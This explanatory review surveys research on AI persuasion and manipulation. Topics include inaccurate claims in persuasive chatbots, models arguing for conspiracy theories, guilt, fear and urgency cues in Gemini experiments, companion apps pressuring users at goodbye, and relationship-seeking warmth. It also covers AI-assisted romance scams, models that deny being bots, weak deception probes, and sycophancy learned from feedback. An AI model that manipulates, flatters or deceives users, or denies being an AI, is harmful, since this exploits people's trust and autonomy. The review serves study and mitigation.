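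The researchers also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive conditions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, opinions moved by an estimated 15.9 points and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

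The falsehoods did not necessarily cause the persuasion, and they look like a by-product of trying to make more claims. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information also made it no more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

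*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI models shifted political attitudes by 8.2 points more than random members of the public, 5.6 more than the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

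The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that could show what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not make the debaters measurably more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers also limited both the speed and the length of the AI's replies to the debaters' level, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

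The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. This suggests that AI persuades better because it can produce more claims, but it doesn't prove it, since the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and the correlation comes from only 13 conditions.

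Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in which AI models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on the petition's website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

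The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other eight, so they could have missed a modest link between attitudes and action. But if much of the effect on signatures comes from getting sympathisers to act, correcting false beliefs would leave much of that effect in place.

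### Whether a stream of facts is rational persuasion

In the attitude experiments, the models mostly offered facts and arguments, as rational persuasion is supposed to. But it is doubtful that the participants could fully examine what they heard.

In the expert comparison, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of claims that were inaccurate and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

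The same method can also support false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With the standard version of the model, arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.9, but the difference in size was not significant. Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, 16 percent of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

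*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* holds that deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. That is plausible for false claims, but it does not settle whether a whole conversation does so when four out of five of its claims are true. The answer depends largely on why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the person cares about, or that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two explanations, people respond to the content of the claims, but in the third they respond to the number of claims, and a chatbot can produce many claims for almost any conclusion.

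The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is correct, so a rapid stream of accurate claims may or may not be rational persuasion. A stream that includes false claims the listener has no time to check is not rational persuasion, even if it looks like an argument. Limiting a chatbot to human speed would reduce the problem, but it would also weaken good arguments.

### Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

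The participants in all these experiments took part for money, but most campaigners cannot pay people to listen to them for 14 minutes. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots would persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods, which is a useful but modest saving. Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and that of a median professional, because its visible influence on the world is smaller than the experiments suggest.

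The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

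However, experiments may understate what AI can do when its behaviour is unrestricted. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the arguments at around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's comments on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some of these accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is only suggestive.

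The objection about attention applies most to campaigns that have to find an audience. It applies less to chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. However, the large effects in these experiments came from models instructed to persuade, and general-purpose chatbots usually have no such instructions.

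### What the benchmarks test

Benchmarks are standard tests that let developers compare models. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all of them test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and three cover true statements that mislead, though not as their main subject. Of these three, WOLF is about misdirection in the party game Werewolf, ELEPHANT is about models going along with a user's framing of a situation, and PersuSafety is about unethical persuasion strategies.

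The imbalance exists because false claims are easier to test for than omissions or misleading truths. A tester needs only the right figure to catch a false claim about visits to the shops. To catch an omission, the tester has to decide what a good answer would have included, and to catch a misleading truth, what the reader would infer. A model could therefore score better on most of these benchmarks by replacing the false claim that "visits rose 20 percent over the year" with the August figure, although the woman would be no better informed.

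Newer work has begun to fill the gap. *JANUS* (2026) is a benchmark for answers that stick to the facts but distort them in pursuit of a goal. It draws on research into how people mislead one another through framing, the order of their arguments and the precision of their numbers. *DECOR* (2026) divides an answer into pieces of information and checks each for faults, including one-sided emphasis that would materially distort a reasonable reader's understanding. The campaign's brief would probably fail this test even if it brought the sceptic closer to her considered view, whereas Tarsney's standard depends on how the brief affects its actual readers.

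### Honesty training and instructions

The obvious remedy for falsehoods is to train a model to say only what its information supports and to admit when it doesn't know. The effect of such training on omissions and misleading truths is less clear, and some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that used an instruction instead. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories using only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims in favour of the theories from 23 percent to 6 percent. Arguments for the theories then increased belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before, while arguments against them worked about as well as before.

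Part of this improvement came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as asked, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64 percent of the standard model's effect, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

A ban on falsehoods is therefore likely to help most when the facts heavily favour one side. Few facts support the theory that governments spray mind-controlling chemicals from aircraft, but plenty support each side of most policy questions, including those about the high street. On such questions a truthful model could easily argue for either side, which fits the earlier evidence that false claims had no special persuasive power.

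Some models resist instructions to promote conspiracy theories more than GPT-4o did. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 21 percent of conversations, while the other three did so in 88 to 97 percent. On average, GPT-5.2 lowered belief in the theories even when instructed to raise it. The experiment does not show which part of GPT-5.2's training was responsible.

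A truthful model could also help people notice what it has left out. Owain Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask such a model whether their view would change much if they spent a day researching the subject themselves. If the chatbot had given the woman only the August figure, an honest answer would be yes. Tarsney likes the idea but doubts that it is enough. People who receive advertisements and campaign messages often have no chance to ask, a trusting user may not think to, and a capable system might give a misleading answer to that question too.

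### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

As a model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is being honest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes despite believing them to be false. It deliberately leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues see advantages in looking for knowing falsehoods, since it is presumably much easier to get models to state them than to get models to deceive strategically.

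A probe of this kind would not flag the August figure, which is true. It should not flag an honest mistake about the annual total either, because the model would have no internal representation that contradicts its statement. It would be most useful when the model represents the correct annual total internally but misstates it.

Probes are not yet reliable even for lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested them on ten sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They trained each probe on the model's internal activity as it processed the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They then measured how often a probe scored a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721.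 Choosing the best probe for each set of answers raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that developers should match a probe to the kind of deception they are worried about. On one set, in which pressure led the model to lie about facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Earlier researchers also found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, which would be a serious problem in a product that many people use to write stories.

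Some of the instructions Natarajan and colleagues used were about partial truths and concealment, so it may be possible to build a probe that detects misleading truths. If a model chooses the August figure to mislead, its internal activity may contain a trace of that aim. But a model that only repeats the figure from a press release has no such aim to detect, though the woman is just as misinformed.

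### Fact-checking and context

Fact-checkers assess what a model said, so they can catch mistakes as well as lies. Corrections can also reverse the effects of false claims. After the conversations in which a model argued for conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversations. The participants received the correction immediately, in a personal conversation, which most fact-checkers can't offer.

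Fact-checkers miss misleading truths because they check statements one at a time. The statement "by August, 20 percent more people were visiting the shops" is correct. The woman inferred from it that the trial was good for trade, which is false, but the chatbot never said so. To correct her, a fact-checker would have to guess what she had inferred, know about the winter and see that it matters to her decision. Fact-checkers also miss omissions, because there is no statement to check.

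The most direct remedy for both omissions and misleading truths is to supply the missing facts. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that read AI-generated statements and attach relevant context. Next to the campaign's brief, the woman would find a note that visits had fallen in the winter and nine shops had closed. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues provided some evidence that language models can do this kind of work, showing that models could find flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. From this record, the woman would learn that the campaign had asked for a persuasive brief, but not that visits had fallen in the winter.

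A defensive system also has to select facts, so it could mislead her in the same way as the brief. Tarsney proposes training it by rewarding statements that bring people closer to the beliefs they reach after sustained inquiry, or having human evaluators investigate a topic themselves and then score the system's notes. Either method would be expensive, but developers would have to use it only about once for each generation of AI systems. Testing persuasive chatbots directly against the same standard would take thousands of hours of human work for each chatbot.

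## Emotional and social pressure

Suppose a retired man asks an animal shelter's chatbot to cancel his £20 monthly donation. The chatbot replies, "I can do that. Your £20 has been feeding Biscuit, the old collie you met in May. Shall I let the staff know that you've decided to stop?" Every word is true, and the man has all the facts he needs. He can also see that the question will embarrass him. He may keep paying anyway, because he doesn't want the staff to think badly of him.

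Emotional and social pressure works on a person's feelings, attachments and sense of obligation, and it can do so without changing what they believe about the facts. A message that applies this pressure can be accurate and omit nothing important. It falls short of coercion because someone pressured not to cancel a service, for example, can still cancel and loses only some peace of mind.

Biscuit's dinner is a real reason for the man to keep giving, and a friend might fairly mention it. The question about the staff is pressure, because it makes cancelling more awkward without giving him any reason to continue.

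### How pressure works

Guilt is the simplest case. Someone who feels he has let others down wants to make up for it, and the chatbot offers him an easy way to do so by continuing to pay. Fear diverts attention. If the chatbot describes a shelter that had to put down healthy dogs after a bad winter, the man will probably think about those dogs and not about how likely this is at his own shelter. Urgency ("the food order goes in at midnight") pushes him to decide before the fear might fade.

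Appeals to conformity and self-doubt weaken a person's confidence in his decision. A chatbot might tell a donor who wants to cancel, "Almost everyone on your street who gave last year is still giving," which makes him feel like the odd one out. It might also say, "You regretted it the last time you cancelled something. Are you sure you're thinking straight?" This encourages him to rely on the chatbot's judgement instead of his own.

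Trust takes longer to build. If the chatbot has asked about his bad knee every evening for six months, it can put pressure on him just by saying it hopes he will stay on as a donor. Nobody who read that message alone would find much pressure in it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points to such prolonged, two-way exchanges as a reason generative AI poses new persuasion risks.

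These mechanisms probably need different remedies. A fact-checker could catch an invented midnight deadline, and a filter for guilt-inducing language might catch the question about the staff, but neither would flag six months of kindness.

### How often a model uses pressure, and what it achieves

In DeepMind experiments published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested several of these tactics on 10,101 people, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

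Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, they might rate their support for live facial recognition by police. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects or unknown ones. A control group then read cards that favoured one side. Everyone else chatted for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

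The instructions to the model came in two versions. Under "explicit steering", the model received instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", it received only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, which did not include trust built up over time. Five correspond to mechanisms described above: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, and making users doubt their perception. The other three were false promises, making users doubt their environment (such as the news or the people around them), and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group).

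In the public policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of the cues in 30.3 percent of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. When another model played the participant, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 percent. The rate fell to 1.9 percent when the model's only task was to help the simulated participant decide. This suggests that an operator can elicit pressure tactics by giving a model a persuasive goal, without asking for them.

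After the conversation, participants gave their view again and could act on it. Depending on the subject, they could sign a petition or ask to talk to an adviser, and they could donate, invest or spend part of their participation bonus. The table shows odds ratios comparing each version of the model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. The first number in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. Italics mark results that are statistically compatible with no effect. In finance, for example, 65 percent of the people who initially preferred the other fund changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards, an odds ratio of 3.44.

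| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway to the extreme of their existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | *1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / *0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | *1.20* / *1.16* | *1.07* / *1.05* |
| Committed bonus money | *1.25* / *1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | *1.16* / *1.02* |

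The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. But the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. They got 46 percent of opponents to change sides, compared with 31 percent for the policy cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health result is therefore weak evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

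Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money on policy and health, but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show how people in each country tended to respond to the whole exercise, not how much the AI added. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from testing a model only on Americans hold elsewhere.

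In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The funds and supplements were fictional, and participants could lose at most a small bonus.

### What removing the cues would change

In public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted manipulative cues, changing the instructions from explicit to non-explicit steering cut the rate of cues by about 70 percent. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, and participants changed sides, signed and donated about as often with either one. If the cues were what changed people's minds, the drop should have made the model much less effective.

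Removing cues would therefore have spared many people an attempt to frighten or shame them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would have changed fewer minds. The most likely explanation is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments, which both versions used. This would fit the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive.

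Both versions of the model produced cues, so this is not a clean test of removing them. At a rate of 8.8 percent, over a third of conversations with five responses would still contain at least one cue if cues occurred at random. The health results also suggest the opposite, that the instruction to manipulate made a difference, since 55 percent of opponents changed sides under explicit steering and 41 percent under non-explicit steering. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, and the two sets of instructions may have differed in other ways that mattered.

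Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction if it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to if it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. A developer who cared only about outcomes might therefore address the last two first. But these are correlations, which the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the causation may be reversed. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

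A developer who wants to remove cues also has to find them. The AI judge agreed with experts on 94.8 percent of clear examples. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent when its verdicts were compared with those of ordinary people on a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People do not agree much about such cases either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and slightly below 0 with the ordinary people.

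The judge is probably good enough to show that one version of a model is much pushier than another, but not to decide whether to block an individual message.

Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute explains in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's responses, but that the effect of those arguments depends on who reads them and what that person already thought.

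### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and many earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then classified the apps' replies.

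On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by hints that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned. In other replies, the chatbot demanded an answer, offered a reason to stay, ignored the goodbye or role-played physically restraining the user.

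To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. When Jessie simply said goodbye back, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. They stayed longest, for 98 seconds, and sent the most messages, 3.60, after a much milder reply in which Jessie accepted the goodbye but added that she wanted to say one more thing first.

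Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these effects. Many people stayed only to finish saying goodbye. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75 percent of participants repeated that they were going and 43 percent replied politely, a few of them reassuring the chatbot.

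A filter for guilt-inducing language would therefore remove the weaker tactics and leave the strongest. The curiosity hook, "One more thing", does not clearly match any of DeepMind's eight cues. User complaints would not help much to identify it either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. The needy reply and the physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The curiosity hook did not, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have an incentive to keep the hook.

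These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave. Guilt could matter more after months of daily conversation. The effect of curiosity doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship, since the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

The obvious design limit is to require a companion to answer a goodbye with a goodbye. Developers could apply this rule without judging whether a message is manipulative, and an outsider could check compliance by repeating the audit. Flourish shows that such a companion is possible, but not which incentive matters, because it differs from the other apps in several ways. It is a public benefit corporation, it focuses on mental health, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The rule would also cover only part of the problem,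 since only 12 to 23 percent of conversations in records from three chatbots included a farewell, though the share was higher in long conversations.

### Attachment without any listed cue

An AI companion could be warm and funny, take an interest in its users' day, and wish them good night whenever they leave, without ever using guilt, fear or a curiosity hook to make them stay. After a month, some users might still be sad whenever a conversation ends and want more AI companionship, even though they enjoy the conversations less than they did at first.

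Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, in five versions with different levels of relationship-seeking behavior.

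The researchers controlled relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The steered model uses h + λv, where h is the model's internal activity and v is the vector for relationship-seeking. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very warm and personal, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers could therefore vary warmth in small steps by changing λ.

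In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage, but they reported more sadness when conversations ended (about 6 points, averaged over the month) and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (also about 6 points). The sadness grew over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined.

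At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 percent did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

The warm, relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold, relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

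It is debatable whether a warm companion of this kind manipulates its users. People also miss good friends, so missing a companion does not prove manipulation. Kirk and colleagues reply that a healthy attachment usually deepens as a relationship brings benefits, whereas here the attachment grew as the benefits people reported declined. But the evidence is fairly modest. Sadness at parting also rose with the cold versions, and mostly in the last week, when people knew they would soon lose daily access. The relationship-seeking versions also simulated emotions and claimed lived experience, which a more honest companion would not do.

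Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference gives a reasonable test for whether an AI companion's warmth is manipulative. The warmth is manipulative if the developer chose it because it brings users back, regardless of whether it does them any good. If the developer chose it because it helps people, and would make the companion cooler on finding that it didn't, it is not manipulative, even if some users become too attached. Both kinds of companion might send exactly the same messages, so a detector that reads only the messages could not tell them apart.

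The remedy has to address how developers choose the level of warmth. They usually train models on ratings that people give after a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing. Collecting ratings after several weeks would correct some of this bias, but developers would still have an incentive to make models warmer, because people still rated the warmer versions 4 points higher in the twentieth session. Developers would also have to measure attachment and wellbeing, and accept lower ratings.

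Attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the model excessive. Slightly reducing the warmth of an overbearing companion could therefore make it more habit-forming. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year.

### Trust that someone puts to use

A person who trusts a companion is also more likely to do what it asks. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks or months befriending a victim by text, then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one company they mapped, about 87 percent of the staff worked on the early stage, finding people and winning their trust. All 34 insiders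 they interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages.

The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made typing errors, paused before replying and stayed offline at night. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent of volunteers agreed to the AI's request, and 18 percent agreed to the human's. Volunteers reported trusting the AI more.

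With 22 people, that is about ten against four. The partners also recommended different apps, with the AI suggesting a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their job, and they were probably less skilled or driven than real scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment does show that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week and win enough trust to get some people to do as it asks.

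Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and checked every message with three existing moderation tools. None of the tools correctly identified any conversation as a scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 percent of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency, but only 2 percent of the romance-baiting conversations, and for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8 percent of the romance-baiting conversations, also for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

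The tools judged one message at a time, and in this kind of scam most messages are harmless by themselves. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns across the whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a way to do this with less computation, in which the detector keeps a running summary instead of rereading the entire history with each new message. But this requires access to the whole conversation. Scammers often move promising targets to encrypted apps and hand them over to senior staff before asking for money. An AI company whose model wrote only the friendly part might never see the request for money.

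Another remedy is to make models admit they are AI. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions from the experiment and asked whether they were bots, and the models denied it every time. Reliable disclosure would undermine a scam that depends on the victim believing a friend is human. It would do much less about attachment to a companion, since everyone in Kirk and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI.

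### Protecting vulnerable users

Average effects are poor evidence of how pressure affects the people it is most likely to harm. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of the UK public, and Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work. Scammers, by contrast, look for people who are lonely, responsive, trusting and well off, and quickly drop everyone else, according to the insiders. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users of AI systems have added to the concern about vulnerable people.

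One way to protect users would be to identify those at risk and treat them differently. An app could regularly ask users how much they enjoy the conversations and how sad they feel when these end, then suggest a break if the answers diverge. Kirk and colleagues used similar questions to classify their participants, but none of these studies tested whether acting on the answers helps. An unscrupulous company could also use the answers to identify the users who would find it hardest to leave.

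Safer defaults for everyone avoid this problem because the developer does not need to know who is vulnerable. A plain goodbye and a less personal manner would be reasonable choices, and participants in the four-week study gradually came to like the cooler versions more. But coldness can also upset people. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

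People who are already attached to a companion chatbot need more care. De Freitas and colleagues recount that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. A developer who suddenly makes a companion less warm could hurt the people the change is meant to protect, so it would be safer to warn them and make the change gradually.

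## Flattery and changed preferences learned from user feedback

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Developers can use these votes to train the next version of the model to give more of the kind of answers people liked. People usually like an answer because it helped them, but they also like praise and agreement, and the training reinforces whatever earns their approval. A model can therefore learn to manipulate people even though nobody intended it to.

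An AI system trained on user feedback may learn sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It may also learn to cause preference change, a lasting shift in what a person wants. Sycophancy wins approval immediately. Changing someone's preferences may lower approval at first, but it raises approval later if the person becomes easier to satisfy.

### Approval now and approval later

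Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to open a café. The rent is too high for the number of customers he expects. If the chatbot tells him this, there is a 60 percent chance he will approve of the answer. If it praises his courage and leaves out the rent, the chance is 80 percent. Training that rewards approval will therefore favour flattery, even if it counts only his reaction to this one answer.

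The same man asks the chatbot every evening for something to read. He likes long history essays, but good ones are hard to find, so he approves of only 60 percent of the suggestions. Angry political commentary is plentiful. He would approve of it 40 percent of the time at first, but suppose that reading it gave him a taste for more, and that he then approved 90 percent of the time. (A real change of taste would take longer than one evening, but two steps are enough to show the incentive.)

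| Suggestion | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essays, which he already likes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Commentary, which changes his taste | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that maximises approval on the first evening suggests history, which earns 0.6 against 0.4 for commentary, but one that maximises total approval over both evenings suggests commentary, which earns 1.3 against 1.2. Commentary's advantage grows with the planning horizon, the period over which training adds up rewards. Over ten evenings, commentary earns 8.5 and history 6.0. Developers often give later rewards less weight, which reduces this advantage. If the second evening counts only γ times as much as the first, the system suggests commentary when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, that is, when γ is more than two-thirds.

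A shorter horizon therefore removes the incentive to change the man's taste in reading, but not the incentive to flatter him about the café. A system that flatters him for immediate approval might still change his preferences by accident, for example by giving him a lasting appetite for praise. A developer could also unknowingly bring the long horizon back by training on single answers but then releasing whichever version gets the best ratings over a month.

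### Control incentives, and whose preferences count

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats incentives as one of four axes of manipulation and describes how a causal influence diagram can reveal them before training. The diagram shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the rewards that training maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

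In the reading example, let a₁ be the first suggestion, s₂ the man's taste on the second evening and r₂ his approval that evening. The path a₁ → s₂ → r₂ gives the system an incentive to control his taste. If training counts only r₁, his approval on the first evening, the path no longer ends in a reward and the incentive disappears. In the café example, the path runs from the answer, through how the man feels about himself, to r₁, all within a single exchange, so shortening the horizon does not remove it.

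The method depends on someone drawing the right diagram, but a person's tastes, beliefs and moods are not neatly separable. If the man reads angry commentary because he now believes that the country is collapsing, a diagram that includes his tastes but not his beliefs would omit the path that led him to read it.

Even with a perfect diagram, it is unclear how to judge the change in the man's taste. Suppose that by his original taste, commentary would still have earned only 0.4 on the second evening. By that taste, two evenings of commentary are worth 0.8 and two evenings of history 1.2, so the system made him worse off. By the taste he has on each evening, the two evenings of commentary are worth 1.3, so he is better off. More data about the man would not settle this, because the disagreement is about which taste to judge by.

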